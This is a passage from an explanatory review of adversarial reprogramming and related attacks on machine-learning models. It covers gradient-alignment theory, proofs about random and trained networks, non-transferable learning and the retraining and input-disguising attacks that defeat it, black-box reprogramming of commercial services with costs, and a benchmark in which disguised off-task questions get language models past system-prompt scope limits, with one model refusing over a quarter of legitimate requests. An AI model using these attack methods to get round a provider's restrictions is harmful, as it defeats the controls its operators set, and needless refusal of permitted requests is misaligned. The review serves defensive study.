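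The paper wrongly adds that r = 1 whenever the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles). For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but their average is (1, 0). The absolute values of the entries add up to 1 in the average and 2 in each gradient, so r = 0.5. The ratio reaches 1 only if no two gradients have opposite signs in the same position.

The mistake affects what the theory implies about large images. If the gradients' entries are independent and normally distributed around zero, r is about 1/√n however large the image is, or 1.4% for n = 5,000 digits. Zheng and colleagues instead expect alignment to rise with the size of the input, because random gradients with many entries are nearly orthogonal. A larger image gives the program more values to adjust, but it doesn't by itself align the digits' gradients.

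### Fourteen reprogramming tasks

The experiments used two large image classifiers, AlexNet and EfficientNet, and CWNet, a small network with four convolutional layers. For each task, the attacker trained a frame-shaped program on 5,000 images for 100 passes and tested it on 1,000 others. The label mapping paired the classes in order. The table covers the twelve tasks in which the new images were digits.

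| Original task | New task | Network | Reprogramming accuracy (%) | r before (%) | r after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 98.1 | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 97.2 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet | MNIST | EfficientNet | 90.6 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| ImageNet | MNIST | AlexNet | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
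| MNIST | Chinese digits | CWNet | 45.3 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | AlexNet | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | CWNet | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |
| None (untrained) | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 28.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| None (untrained) | MNIST | AlexNet | 20.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| None (untrained) | MNIST | EfficientNet | 11.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| None (untrained) | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 9.0 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

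The other two tasks were CIFAR-10 on the two ImageNet networks, and AlexNet reached 46.0% there.

The AlexNet results are the most useful to a defender because only the network's training changes, not its design. After training on ImageNet, AlexNet could be reprogrammed to classify 90.1% of MNIST digits correctly, but after training on Chinese digits the figure was only 21.8%. So the resistance came from the training rather than from CWNet's small size. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works best when the new task is simple and the network has learned a complicated function. A large network trained on a small, simple dataset may learn only a simple function, because many of its layers end up doing nearly the same thing.

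But the attack on the digit networks was fairly weak. These networks have only ten outputs, and the attacker tied each one to a single new class. Zheng and colleagues argue that a better pairing would help with at most three of the ten classes, because the networks put almost all the new digits into very few classes. But they didn't try a mapping that weighs all ten scores together, which might overcome part of the resistance. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, such mappings greatly improved reprogramming of ordinary ImageNet networks.

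Restricting the program's size had less effect than the formula suggests. Limiting the attacker to a 64-by-64-pixel square around each MNIST digit cut the number of program pixels from 49,392 to 3,312. If the gradients were equally large everywhere, the formula would give about a fifteenth of the original reduction in the loss. Yet accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 76.5% on AlexNet and from 90.6% to 70.6% on EfficientNet.

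### Can alignment predict which networks are safe?

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that the experiments don't support using r to tell, before an attack, whether a network is safe. Alignment before reprogramming had no significant correlation with success. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to two outliers, the networks trained on Chinese digits and reprogrammed for MNIST. But these had the highest alignment of all and were among the hardest to reprogram, so a provider would especially need r to be accurate for them.

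A linear model with two classes shows how alignment can be misleading. Let s be the model's score for class A minus its score for class B, and suppose that s = 4 for every digit, giving A a 98% probability. Half the digits belong to each class. The A digits have almost no loss and tiny gradients, while the B digits have large gradients that all point the same way, so r is 96%. A program that lowers s to 0 cuts the average loss from 2.02 to 0.69. But because it lowers s equally for every digit, the model now gives both classes equal probability every time and is still no better than guessing. The two groups of gradients are now equal and opposite, so r has fallen to 0.

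The Chinese-digit networks follow a similar pattern. Before reprogramming, they put nearly all MNIST digits into a few classes, and during the search r fell from over 92% to about 5%. The early agreement probably arose only because the digits all had to be moved out of the wrong class.

Alignment after reprogramming (r) has a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. Englert and Lazić find this unsurprising and see no clear way to predict success from it, since an attacker can measure r only after finishing the search for a program. High alignment could also be a result of successful reprogramming rather than its cause. With 100 digits whose gradients are random and equally large, r is about 10%. If the program then classifies 96 of them so confidently that their gradients almost vanish, only four gradients contribute much to r, which rises to about 50%.

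### A proof that random networks can be reprogrammed

Englert and Lazić asked instead how training affects a network's vulnerability, beginning with networks that have had no training. They studied a simple type with two layers:

N(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x), summed over j = 1, …, k

Each of the k units computes a weighted sum of the d input values, outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative, and adds its output to the total with a positive or negative weight aⱼ. All the weights are random. The sign of N(x) is the network's answer.

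The adversarial task, loosely modelled on the nearly black-and-white images of MNIST, also has two classes. Each class has a template, a list of d values that differ only in sign, and the two templates are exact opposites. An example is a copy of a template in which each sign is flipped with probability ½ − τ. With τ = 0.1, each sign has a 40% chance of being flipped, so little can be learned about the class from any single value.

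For this task, some of the random units push the answer in the right direction and others in the wrong one. The program adds a fixed amount to each unit's sum, whatever the input. Englert and Lazić choose the program so that this amount is zero for the helpful units and a large negative number for the unhelpful ones, which mostly switches them off. In a network with 1,000 units and 10,000 input values, this means solving 1,000 equations with 10,000 unknowns, which is almost always possible. They prove that the reprogrammed network's expected accuracy approaches 100% as the number of input values grows, provided that there are no more units than input values and the task isn't too hard for the network's width.

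The proof limits the number of units so that these equations can be solved, but networks with more units aren't necessarily safe. The proof also assumes that the attacker knows all the weights, and it shows only that a good program exists, not that gradient descent will find it.

### Why did untrained networks resist in 2018?

The proof seems to conflict with the results of Elsayed and colleagues, who reprogrammed only one of their six untrained networks well. They suggested that the random weights might be badly scaled, which would make a program hard to find. Englert and Lazić tested a version of this idea.

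Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which use values recorded during training to shift and rescale numbers to a standard average and spread. An untrained network has no recorded values, so under the usual software settings these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić therefore passed one batch of 50 random-noise images through each untrained network and let the layers record their averages and spreads. They did not change the random weights, and they kept the whole network fixed during the attack.

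The 2022 study also tested two ways of combining the digit with the program. One put the digit inside a frame, as in 2018, and the other enlarged the digit to the full size of the image and blended it faintly with the program. The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST for the four networks that appear in both studies. The frame results are the best of nine digit sizes, and the blended results use a digit weight of about 4.6%. The 2022 figures are averages over five random networks.

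| Network | Trained, 2018 | Untrained, 2018 | Untrained with normalisation, frame | Untrained with normalisation, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 38.2 | 72.0 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 79.1 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 88.8 |

Three of the four untrained networks became much easier to reprogram, even with a frame. A longer search doesn't explain the difference, because the attack on an untrained Inception V3 used about 20 million passes through the network in 2018 and only 1.2 million in 2022. EfficientNet changed even more. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, an untrained EfficientNet scored 11.8% on MNIST with or without the program, while Englert and Lazić reached 91.8% on the version they tested. ResNet V2 50 became harder to reprogram, for reasons that are unclear, and the two studies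 differ in more than the normalisation.

The attack on untrained networks also worked on harder images, though less well. With the same blend, accuracy was between 70% and 77% on small pictures of clothing and between 43% and 76% on handwritten Japanese characters. At other settings, some attempts failed completely while others on the same design succeeded, so the averages don't show how much the results depended on chance.

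Nobody gains much by reprogramming an untrained network, but these results are a reason for anyone designing a defence to be wary of apparent resistance. The 2018 networks looked resistant mainly because the search for a program went badly, and a small numerical adjustment fixed that. A poor search may also explain why a trained network appears to resist. A provider can't use badly scaled internal numbers as a defence, because they would also make the network worse at its original task.

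### Training that makes reprogramming fail

Englert and Lazić also prove that one kind of training can block reprogramming if the training data is orthogonally separable. This means that multiplying any two training examples value by value and adding the results gives a positive total if they belong to the same class, and zero or a negative total if they don't. For example, (2, 1) and (1, 2) could form one class and (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) the other.

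If a two-layer network trains on such data indefinitely, in very small steps, each of its units either fades away or settles on one of two directions, v₊ for the first class and v₋ for the second. However many units the network has, it ends up computing, apart from its overall scale,

N(x) = max(0, v₊·x) − max(0, v₋·x)

Adding a program p changes the two sums by the same amounts, v₊·p and v₋·p, for every input. The attacker can therefore adjust only two numbers, whereas in a random network they could switch hundreds of units on or off separately. This is close to the linear model, which an attacker can't reprogram at all.

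For the two-template task, Englert and Lazić prove that no program can achieve an accuracy above

½ + ½ · exp(−2dτ²c²)

Here c is the cosine of the angle between v₊ − v₋, the direction the network has learned, and the direction that separates the templates. The limit applies when c is negative, meaning that the new task partly opposes the old one under the chosen label mapping. With d = 10,000, τ = 0.1 and c = −0.2, accuracy can't exceed about 50.02%.

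The theorem gives weaker protection than it seems to. If the new task is unrelated to the old one, c typically has a magnitude of about 0.01, and the formula allows an accuracy of 99%. The reprogrammed network should still do poorly on such a task, because its output depends on only two weighted sums of the input, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The attacker can also change the label mapping. A real attacker knows the task and can choose the mapping to suit it, which matters because each of the two possible mappings fails on some tasks. With c = −0.2, for example, the network tends to give each class the other's label, and the attacker can correct this by swapping the labels.

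Real images also violate the assumption about the data. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the total for two photographs can't be negative, and it is zero only if they have no bright pixel in common. Englert and Lazić suggest that longer training could be a defence, but they don't test this. The theorem doesn't establish how long a deep network would have to be trained, or whether it would reach such a simple form.

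### What could a designer do with this?

A network could accept only small images. Shrinking each input from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64 would cut its colour values from 150,528 to 12,288. But Wang and colleagues' attack with a trained input layer worked well on an undefended network that takes 32 by 32 pixel inputs. Shrinking images also removes detail that the original task may need.

A provider could also leave no room for the program, for instance by cropping the edges of each image. This would disrupt a program that forms a frame around the digit, but not one that covers the digit itself. In Englert and Lazić's experiments, blending the program with the digit generally worked better than using a frame.

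Training a network to have low gradient alignment is harder still, because the alignment depends on the new images and the label mapping, and the provider knows neither. There are about 10³⁰ ways to match ten digits with ten different ImageNet classes. The provider could instead try to make all input gradients small, since *Neural Network Reprogrammability* hypothesises that networks are reprogrammable because they are sensitive to their input. Adversarial training already reduces that sensitivity, but it gives partial protection at best.

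Keeping the learned function simple is the approach with the best evidence, based on AlexNet's fall from 90.1% to 21.8%. A provider whose model only reads digits may get some of this protection without extra work. The approach is much less useful for a model that recognises a thousand kinds of object, because such a model has to be complicated and attackers have more reason to target it. Developers can instead train a broad model specifically to fail on other data, which doesn't require the whole function to be simple.

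No one seems to have tested how broad a network can be before it becomes easy to reprogram. An experimenter could train the same design on 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, keep the number of training images equal, and attack each version with the best available program and label mapping. If resistance disappeared at 100 classes, simplicity would protect only very narrow models.

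## Can a model or a service be limited to its permitted use?

A developer can use a method called non-transferable learning to train a model to fail on data outside its permitted use, even if the model is broad and complicated. Researchers have tested this method in many ways, but apparently never against reprogramming. In 2025, one team largely defeated it on some images by changing only the inputs. A provider can also control who sends queries, how many they send and how much each answer reveals, but these controls exist mostly as advice. Language models need a different kind of limit, because people use them by giving them new tasks.

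### Training a model to fail

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, proposed the method to protect models as intellectual property. (They are not the team behind HRS.) The developer chooses some data on which the model should work and some on which it should fail, then trains the model to minimise

L = L_P − min(β, α · L_F · D)

L_P is the loss on permitted data and L_F is the loss on forbidden data. D measures how differently the network represents the two, α is a constant, and β is a constant that caps the second term. Minimising L makes the model more accurate on permitted data and less accurate on forbidden data. Without the cap, the second term could grow so large that training would do little to reduce L_P.

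To compute D, the developer compares features, the lists of numbers that the network's lower layers produce for each image. Two lists z and z′ have similarity exp(−‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The distance between the two kinds of data is then

(average similarity within permitted data) + (average similarity within forbidden data) − 2 · (average similarity between the two)

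This distance is 0 if both kinds of data have the same features, and close to 2 if each forms a tight cluster far from the other. D is the distance times a constant, with its own cap. Wang, Xu and colleagues included D because training might otherwise change only the network's final layer, which someone could repair with a few labelled examples.

If the developer doesn't know what the forbidden data will look like, a second network generates variations on the permitted images to use in place of that data. The table shows accuracy in per cent for networks trained to read MNIST digits. The other four collections also contain the digits 0 to 9, but in different styles.

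| Test images | Ordinary training | Forbidden data known | Forbidden data unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (permitted) | 98.9 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| Digits scanned from envelopes | 86.4 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| House numbers | 33.3 | 13.1 | 20.8 |
| MNIST digits on varied backgrounds | 57.4 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Synthetic digits | 35.7 | 8.9 | 11.0 |

The method worked less well in some other combinations. When the forbidden data was unknown, a network trained on synthetic digits still classified 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly, down from 60.4%.

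### Why reprogramming is a different test

In these experiments, the forbidden images belong to the same classes as the permitted ones, and the barrier succeeds if the model mislabels them. A reprogramming attacker usually brings images from new classes and doesn't need the model to label them correctly. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) lists eleven methods of this kind, nine of which assume that permitted and forbidden data share the same classes.

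An attacker could undo some barriers with a label mapping alone. One of the listed methods trains the model to give each forbidden image the next label, so that a 3 is labelled 4. If this worked perfectly, the model's accuracy would fall to zero, but an attacker could recover every answer by subtracting one. The accuracies in the table are near 10% rather than zero, so they don't suggest such a consistent shift. Another method, SOPHON, can train the model to give all classes the same probability on forbidden data, which would leave an attacker much less information for recovering the answers.

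The distance D has a related weakness. It separates forbidden images from permitted ones, but the forbidden classes can still have different features, so an attacker who combines all of the model's output scores might be able to tell those classes apart. A method called NTP addresses this more directly by bringing the averages of the forbidden classes closer together and increasing the spread within each class. The label mapping in *You Only Reprogram Once* relies on the same two properties, though measured in the output scores, so NTP may be a better starting point for a defence against reprogramming. But NTP needs labelled examples of the forbidden task, and a provider rarely knows what task an attacker will choose.

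The provider could instead search for adversarial programs during training and teach the model to fail on images that carry them. SOPHON does something similar against attackers who retrain a model. It simulates several steps of retraining on forbidden data and trains the model to keep failing on that data afterwards. Hong and colleagues tested SOPHON on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two photograph collections that share nine of their ten classes. SOPHON lowered accuracy on permitted data from 88.2% to 69.5%, yet retraining still raised accuracy on forbidden data from 24.8% to 72.9%. Adversarial programs have far fewer values than a network has weights, so they may be easier to train against, but nobody seems to have tried.

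### Attacks that retrain the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues found that six methods for removing watermarks (hidden marks of ownership in a model) failed to break their barrier. Hong and colleagues then tested five barriers against fifteen attacks, and the barriers did much worse. An ordinary network classified 65.7% of the forbidden photographs correctly, averaged over training on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10. The barriers cut this to between 9.9% and 24.8%. An attack called TransNTL, which retrains the model on slightly distorted permitted images, raised accuracy back to between 44.3% and 63.7%. The attacker needed only a tenth of the permitted training data and no forbidden images.

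The barriers also reduced accuracy on permitted data more when the images were harder. On DomainNet, a collection of images in six visual styles, accuracy on permitted data fell from 45.6% to 7.6% with the original method.

All fifteen attacks change the model's weights, so none of them is reprogramming. They matter for models that anyone can download, because an attacker who has the weights can either retrain the model or reprogram it. For a model available only through a paid service, Hong and colleagues did not establish whether an attacker who can't retrain it could still get past the barrier.

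### An attack through the inputs

The same three researchers and two others soon found that such an attacker could. In *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) train a disguising network to redraw each forbidden image so that it looks like permitted data. A second network learns to tell the redrawn images from real permitted ones, and the attacker trains the disguising network to make this as hard as possible. A third network reconstructs the original image from the redrawn one, which keeps the disguise from erasing the object in the picture.

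The attacker can then use the target model's outputs to refine the disguise. The aim is to make the model's confidence, and the spread of its answers over the classes, about the same for redrawn images as for permitted ones. The attacker estimates the gradients from queries, much as in black-box reprogramming. The attack needs 1% of the permitted data and some forbidden images, which don't have to be labelled.

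The table shows percentage accuracy on forbidden data. CUTI-domain, a later barrier, also trains the model on images that combine the style of permitted data with the content of forbidden data.

| Permitted data | Forbidden data | Barrier | No disguise | Disguise made without the model | Disguise refined with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Original method | 9.8 | 59.6 | 61.4 |
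| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.0 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | Original method | 11.0 | 32.3 | 39.8 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.9 | 37.2 | 43.5 |

The refined disguise reached only 21.7% and 25.4% on two collections from VisDA. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the larger gap between the two kinds of image.

Most of the recovery came from disguises made without querying the target model. Withholding the scores would therefore have reduced this attacker's recovery by at most 7.5 percentage points. Stateful detection would also have no repetitive search to catch, because the attacker can prepare the whole disguise elsewhere and then send each finished image once.

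Like reprogramming, this attack changes only the inputs of a fixed model. It differs in that the model still does its original task, with the same classes and labels, and the disguising network computes a separate change for every image. Making one photograph resemble another in style is also easier than making a photograph classifier read digits. But a reprogramming attacker has labelled examples, which Xiang and colleagues did without. Their result makes it doubtful that a barrier based on how the input looks would stop reprogramming, but only an attack with a single learned program could show whether it would.

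Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested a barrier that the user can unlock with a faint, fixed pattern. The developer trains the model to work only on permitted images that carry this pattern. They left the question of whether the pattern could be forged for later work. A customer who has the pattern for legitimate use could also build it into an adversarial program, so the barrier would have to hold even when the pattern is present. A network trained on digits with varied backgrounds classified 9.5% of forbidden plain MNIST digits correctly without the pattern and 42.7% with it. In most other cases, the pattern helped little with forbidden digits.

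### What a provider can do

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for security reviews (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), lists reprogramming as one of eleven threats to machine-learning systems. Its example is a face-recognition service with weak access controls, which outsiders build into an app for making deepfakes. The recogniser may still be doing its original task, so the example is closer to ordinary misuse than to reprogramming as Elsayed and colleagues define it.

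Marshall and colleagues recommend authentication between the customer's software and the service, access controls, and closing offenders' accounts. They also recommend a service-level agreement, by which they mean a deadline for fixing a reported problem. They regard reprogramming as abuse and expect providers to respond more often by disabling the offender's account than by opening a security investigation. A later Microsoft page on threat modelling, which refers readers to the 2019 guidance, adds logging to detect misuse and trace it to a user.

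Several other measures that might hinder reprogramming appear in the 2019 guidance under different threats:

- a minimum time between queries, against misclassification attacks
- limits on the number of queries, and answers that contain only what the customer needs, against people who try to recover training data
- rounded confidence scores, against people who copy a model

Marshall and colleagues give no data on how well any of these measures works against reprogramming. Most of them also depend on other safeguards. For example, a provider can close an account or enforce its terms of service only after noticing the abuse, and the attacker can then open another account unless authentication makes that difficult.

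The effect of a rate limit is easier to estimate. At one query per second, an attack with 26,400 queries takes a little over seven hours. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would extend that to almost four weeks, but an attacker with ten accounts could finish in less than three days. The 100 million queries that Zhang and colleagues needed for flower photographs would take more than three years on one account, even at one query per second. A rate limit would also keep restricting the attacker after the program was finished, because every new image requires a query. Honest customers with many images would face the same restriction.

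### What the attack costs at commercial prices

In 2020, Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed services from Clarifai and Microsoft and measured what an attacker would pay. They used two Clarifai services, one that flags images unsuitable for work and has two outputs, and one for content moderation that has five. On Microsoft's Custom Vision, they used a model that recognises 43 traffic signs. As before, q is the number of altered versions of each image used per gradient estimate.

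| Service | New task | q | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, unsuitable images | Autism | 15 | 12,800 | 64.0 | $14.24 |
| Clarifai, unsuitable images | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.7 | $23.20 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Autism | 15 | 11,900 | 65.1 | $13.52 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.3 | $23.04 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Retinopathy | 15 | 15,200 | 71.0 | $18.24 |
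| Clarifai, moderation | Retinopathy | 25 | 26,400 | 72.8 | $31.68 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.2 | $3.72 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 5 | 5,580 | 62.3 | $11.16 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.8 | $20.46 |

These prices would deter almost nobody, but the attacker doesn't always get much for the money. The autism task has two classes of nearly equal size, so the $3.72 attack did no better than guessing. For retinopathy, Tsai and colleagues reached 73.4% by training a ResNet-50 from scratch, using twice as many training images as the Clarifai attack. The autism results are more impressive, because retraining a publicly available ResNet-50 gave only 52.9%. But each autism test had only about 104 people, so differences of a few points between the rows may be due to chance.

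The Microsoft test also shows that some services would gain little from blocking reprogramming. Custom Vision trains models on labelled images that customers upload, so a customer could probably have uploaded the brain scans and trained a model on them directly.

Having a small number of outputs didn't prevent the attack either, since an attacker could still use a service with only two to separate the two groups in the autism data. But fewer outputs do limit how many new classes an attacker can read from a single label.

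On a paid service, the attacker also pays for each use of the finished program. The provider loses money on these queries only if it sells them below cost or gives them away, or if the attacker uses someone else's account. A higher price would discourage honest customers as well as attackers, and it wouldn't stop an attacker whose forbidden use is worth more than the fee.

### Returning less information

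Tsai and colleagues' method depends on confidence scores. Suppose a small change to the program raises the probability of the right class from 0.1003 to 0.1004. The attacker can estimate a slope from that difference, but not if the service rounds its scores to two decimal places. If the service returns only the most probable label, that label will usually be the same before and after the change, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

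The attacker can respond by making larger changes or by looking for changes that switch the label. Nobody appears to have measured how many extra queries this takes in reprogramming. Labels alone were enough in Ye and colleagues' experiment with rotated digits, but that attacker had only four rotations to choose from. Finding values for a large border of pixels is much harder without scores.

Customers may also need the scores, for instance to send uncertain cases to a person. Rounding the scores would affect them less than removing them. Marshall and colleagues point out that most legitimate users don't need several decimal places.

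### Keeping a language model to its task

*Neural Network Reprogrammability* groups prompting with reprogramming because both can change a model's task. Changing an image classifier's task is abuse, or at least unexpected, whereas language models are normally used this way. A company that uses a language model to answer questions about medical appointments therefore needs it to refuse some tasks while still accepting many different requests.

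*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well instructions limit a model to its permitted use. The researchers gave each model 21 jobs, one at a time, each through a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before a user's messages). The prompts described the job, listed permitted and forbidden requests, and gave examples of correct refusals. The researchers then sent three kinds of question: ones that belonged to the job, unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions rewritten to look as if they belonged to the job. The table gives the English results for some of the models, with their number of parameters (adjustable weights) in billions.

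| Model | Permitted requests accepted (%) | Plain off-task questions refused (%) | Disguised off-task questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 |

Several models could keep to their permitted task when users openly asked for something else, but most of them answered the majority of disguised questions. Mistral resisted disguised questions far better than the others, but it also refused more than a quarter of legitimate requests. A larger model wasn't necessarily better, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 refused 46.0% of disguised questions, well above the largest version. These models are no longer new, and later ones may do better.

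Lei and colleagues improved refusals by adding prompt text that directs the model back to its instructions. They report gains of 41% for Llama-3.3 (70B) and 27% for Qwen-3 (30B). Directing the model back to the user's actual question produced gains of up to 23%.

A developer can also train a model to stay within its permitted use. Wang, Xu and colleagues had suggested this as a future use of non-transferable learning. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared prompting with several kinds of training, including circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing of unwanted requests. Their tests covered three families of models and included attacks, and they concluded that developers can restrict a language model to chosen tasks.

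Like reprogramming, the disguised questions get a model to do a forbidden task through its input alone. But Lei and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to rewrite each question separately, rather than learning one program for all of them. An attacker with a model that capable could often use it to answer the question directly, so the disguise is useful mainly when the restricted model is better at the task than the rewriting model.

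## How much clean accuracy does each defence cost?

Most of these defences make a model less accurate on its original task, which affects honest customers even when nobody attacks. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this loss for several defences on one small CIFAR-10 classifier. The randomised defences reduced clean accuracy by between almost nothing and about 4 percentage points, and adversarial training reduced it by about 7. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much protection against reprogramming a defence gives per point of accuracy lost.

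### The measured losses

In the table below, the numbers after HRS show how many channels each block has. The spread is the deviation reported with each CIFAR-10 accuracy, probably because a random network scores slightly differently each time it classifies the same images. The accuracy for adversarial training is the undefended accuracy minus 7.11 points, the loss reported for a version that stopped 56.6% of misclassification attacks.

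| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Points lost | Spread (points) | MNIST accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.17 | – | – | 99.04 |
| SAP | 79.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 99.02 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 79.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 98.98 |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 78.65 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 98.68 |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 76.02 | 3.15 | 0.25 | – |
| Gaussian noise | 78.04 | 1.13 | 0.07 | 99.02 |
| HRS, 10 × 10 | 78.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 98.95 |
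| HRS, 20 × 20 | 78.76 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 98.91 |
| HRS, 30 × 30 | 78.69 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 98.85 |
| HRS, 5 × 5 × 5 | 74.92 | 4.25 | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 72.06 | 7.11 | – | – |

HRS with 30 × 30 channels got only 48 more of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images wrong than the undefended network. The 10 × 10 version's loss of accuracy is smaller than the spread and could be zero. Adversarial training raised the error rate from about 21% to 28%, an increase of a third.

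The noise-based defences lost little accuracy partly because the researchers made them weak. The recommended amount of Gaussian noise cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 60%, so Wang and colleagues used a tenth of it. The undefended network is also wrong about a fifth of the time. Current classifiers do much better on CIFAR-10, and HRS might reduce their accuracy by more or less than it reduced this network's. Non-transferable learning can reduce accuracy far more than any defence in the table. SOPHON, for example, lost 18.7 points on permitted photographs.

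A separate detector leaves the classifier unchanged, but it can block honest users. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 varied images, the detector raises false alarms at the intended rate of 0.1%, and the service closes an account at the first flag. On average, about 37% of the images never reach the classifier. If the classifier is right 78% of the time, the customer gets correct answers for about 49% of the images. Rejecting only the flagged images, without closing the account, would lower the 78% by less than 0.1 percentage points.

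### The defence efficiency score

Wang and colleagues proposed the defence efficiency score (DES) to compare defences that differ in both protection and accuracy:

DES = Δd / (Δt + 0.002)

Δd is the rise in the defence rate, the share of misclassification attacks that fail. Δt is the loss of clean accuracy. Both are fractions, so a loss of one percentage point is 0.01. The constant keeps the score from becoming very large when the loss is close to zero, or from turning negative when a defended network is slightly more accurate than the original.

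Take projected gradient descent (PGD) with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. It succeeded every time against the noise-based defences, so the undefended network's defence rate is presumably zero. Adversarial training then scores

0.566 / (0.0711 + 0.002) ≈ 7.7

HRS with 30 × 30 channels stopped 48.9% of the attacks and scores

0.489 / (0.0048 + 0.002) ≈ 72

HRS scores about nine times as high, although adversarial training stopped more attacks.

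The HRS score is very sensitive to small errors in the measured loss because its denominator is small. If the true loss were 0.23 points higher or lower, which is the spread in the table, the score would fall to 54 or rise to 109. The same change would only move adversarial training's score between 7.5 and 8.0. Without the constant in the denominator, HRS would score 102.

The published scores are averages over weaker and stronger versions of each defence. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, adversarial training scores 7.37, close to its value above, and HRS scores 35.43, about half its value above. The HRS average covers versions from 5 × 5 to 30 × 30 channels, and the smaller ones stop fewer attacks, which could explain the lower score. But a clean accuracy loss of 1.2 points instead of 0.48 would also bring the 30 × 30 score down to 35. On MNIST, where most defences reduce accuracy very little, Gaussian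 noise scored higher than HRS under CW-PGD, at 82.76 against 74.90.

A defence can score highly without giving much protection. One that stopped 5% of attacks without reducing accuracy would score 25, more than three times as much as adversarial training. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest first choosing an acceptable range of protection or accuracy loss, then comparing scores only among defences within that range.

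The score also depends on how a developer strengthens HRS. This table uses CW-PGD at 8/255 and again assumes that the undefended network has a defence rate of zero.

| HRS version | Paths | Attacks that failed (%) | Points lost | DES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block of 5 channels | 5 | 14.5 | 0.39 | 25 |
| Two blocks of 5 | 25 | 18.8 | 0.43 | 30 |
| Three blocks of 5 | 125 | 34.1 | 4.25 | 7.7 |
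| Two blocks of 30 | 900 | 45.5 | 0.48 | 67 |

The first three versions of HRS have the same number of weights. Adding the third block nearly doubled the share of failed attacks but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, perhaps because the top layers received more varied input from the layers below. Adding channels gave more protection with almost no loss of accuracy, but it required six times as many weights and therefore more memory.

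### A score for reprogramming

These scores all concern misclassification. A score for reprogramming could use the same formula, with the fall in reprogramming accuracy as Δd. We know how much clean accuracy HRS loses, because the 2019 reprogramming test used the same defended networks. But Δd is missing, because Wang and colleagues published the defended networks' reprogramming accuracy only as curves.

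Without a defence, the attacker reached 95.07% accuracy with the larger kernel. Hypothetical reductions from this figure show how such a score would behave. If HRS with 30 × 30 channels lowered the attacker's accuracy to 15%, it would score 118. A fall to 70% would score 37, slightly above the published HRS average for misclassification, although the attacker could still classify most digits correctly. Even a fall to 90%, which would barely hinder the attacker, would score 7.5.

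In the 2018 experiment, the adversarially trained Inception V3 lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy and lowered reprogramming accuracy by 0.01 points, a reduction of roughly 0.02 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. The robust networks in Li and colleagues' study would do better by this measure. On house numbers, reprogramming accuracy was about 41 points lower on the robust network than on an ordinary one, so even if the robust network had lost 15 points of clean accuracy, the ratio would be 2.7. The 15-point loss is a guess. Measuring each network's accuracy on ImageNet would give the real figure, though the networks also differ in other ways.

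A more useful measure for a provider would be how much clean accuracy it must give up to make the reprogrammed model too inaccurate to be worth using. That amount depends on the attacker's task, so each task would need a separate figure.

### Does a good model have to be reprogrammable?

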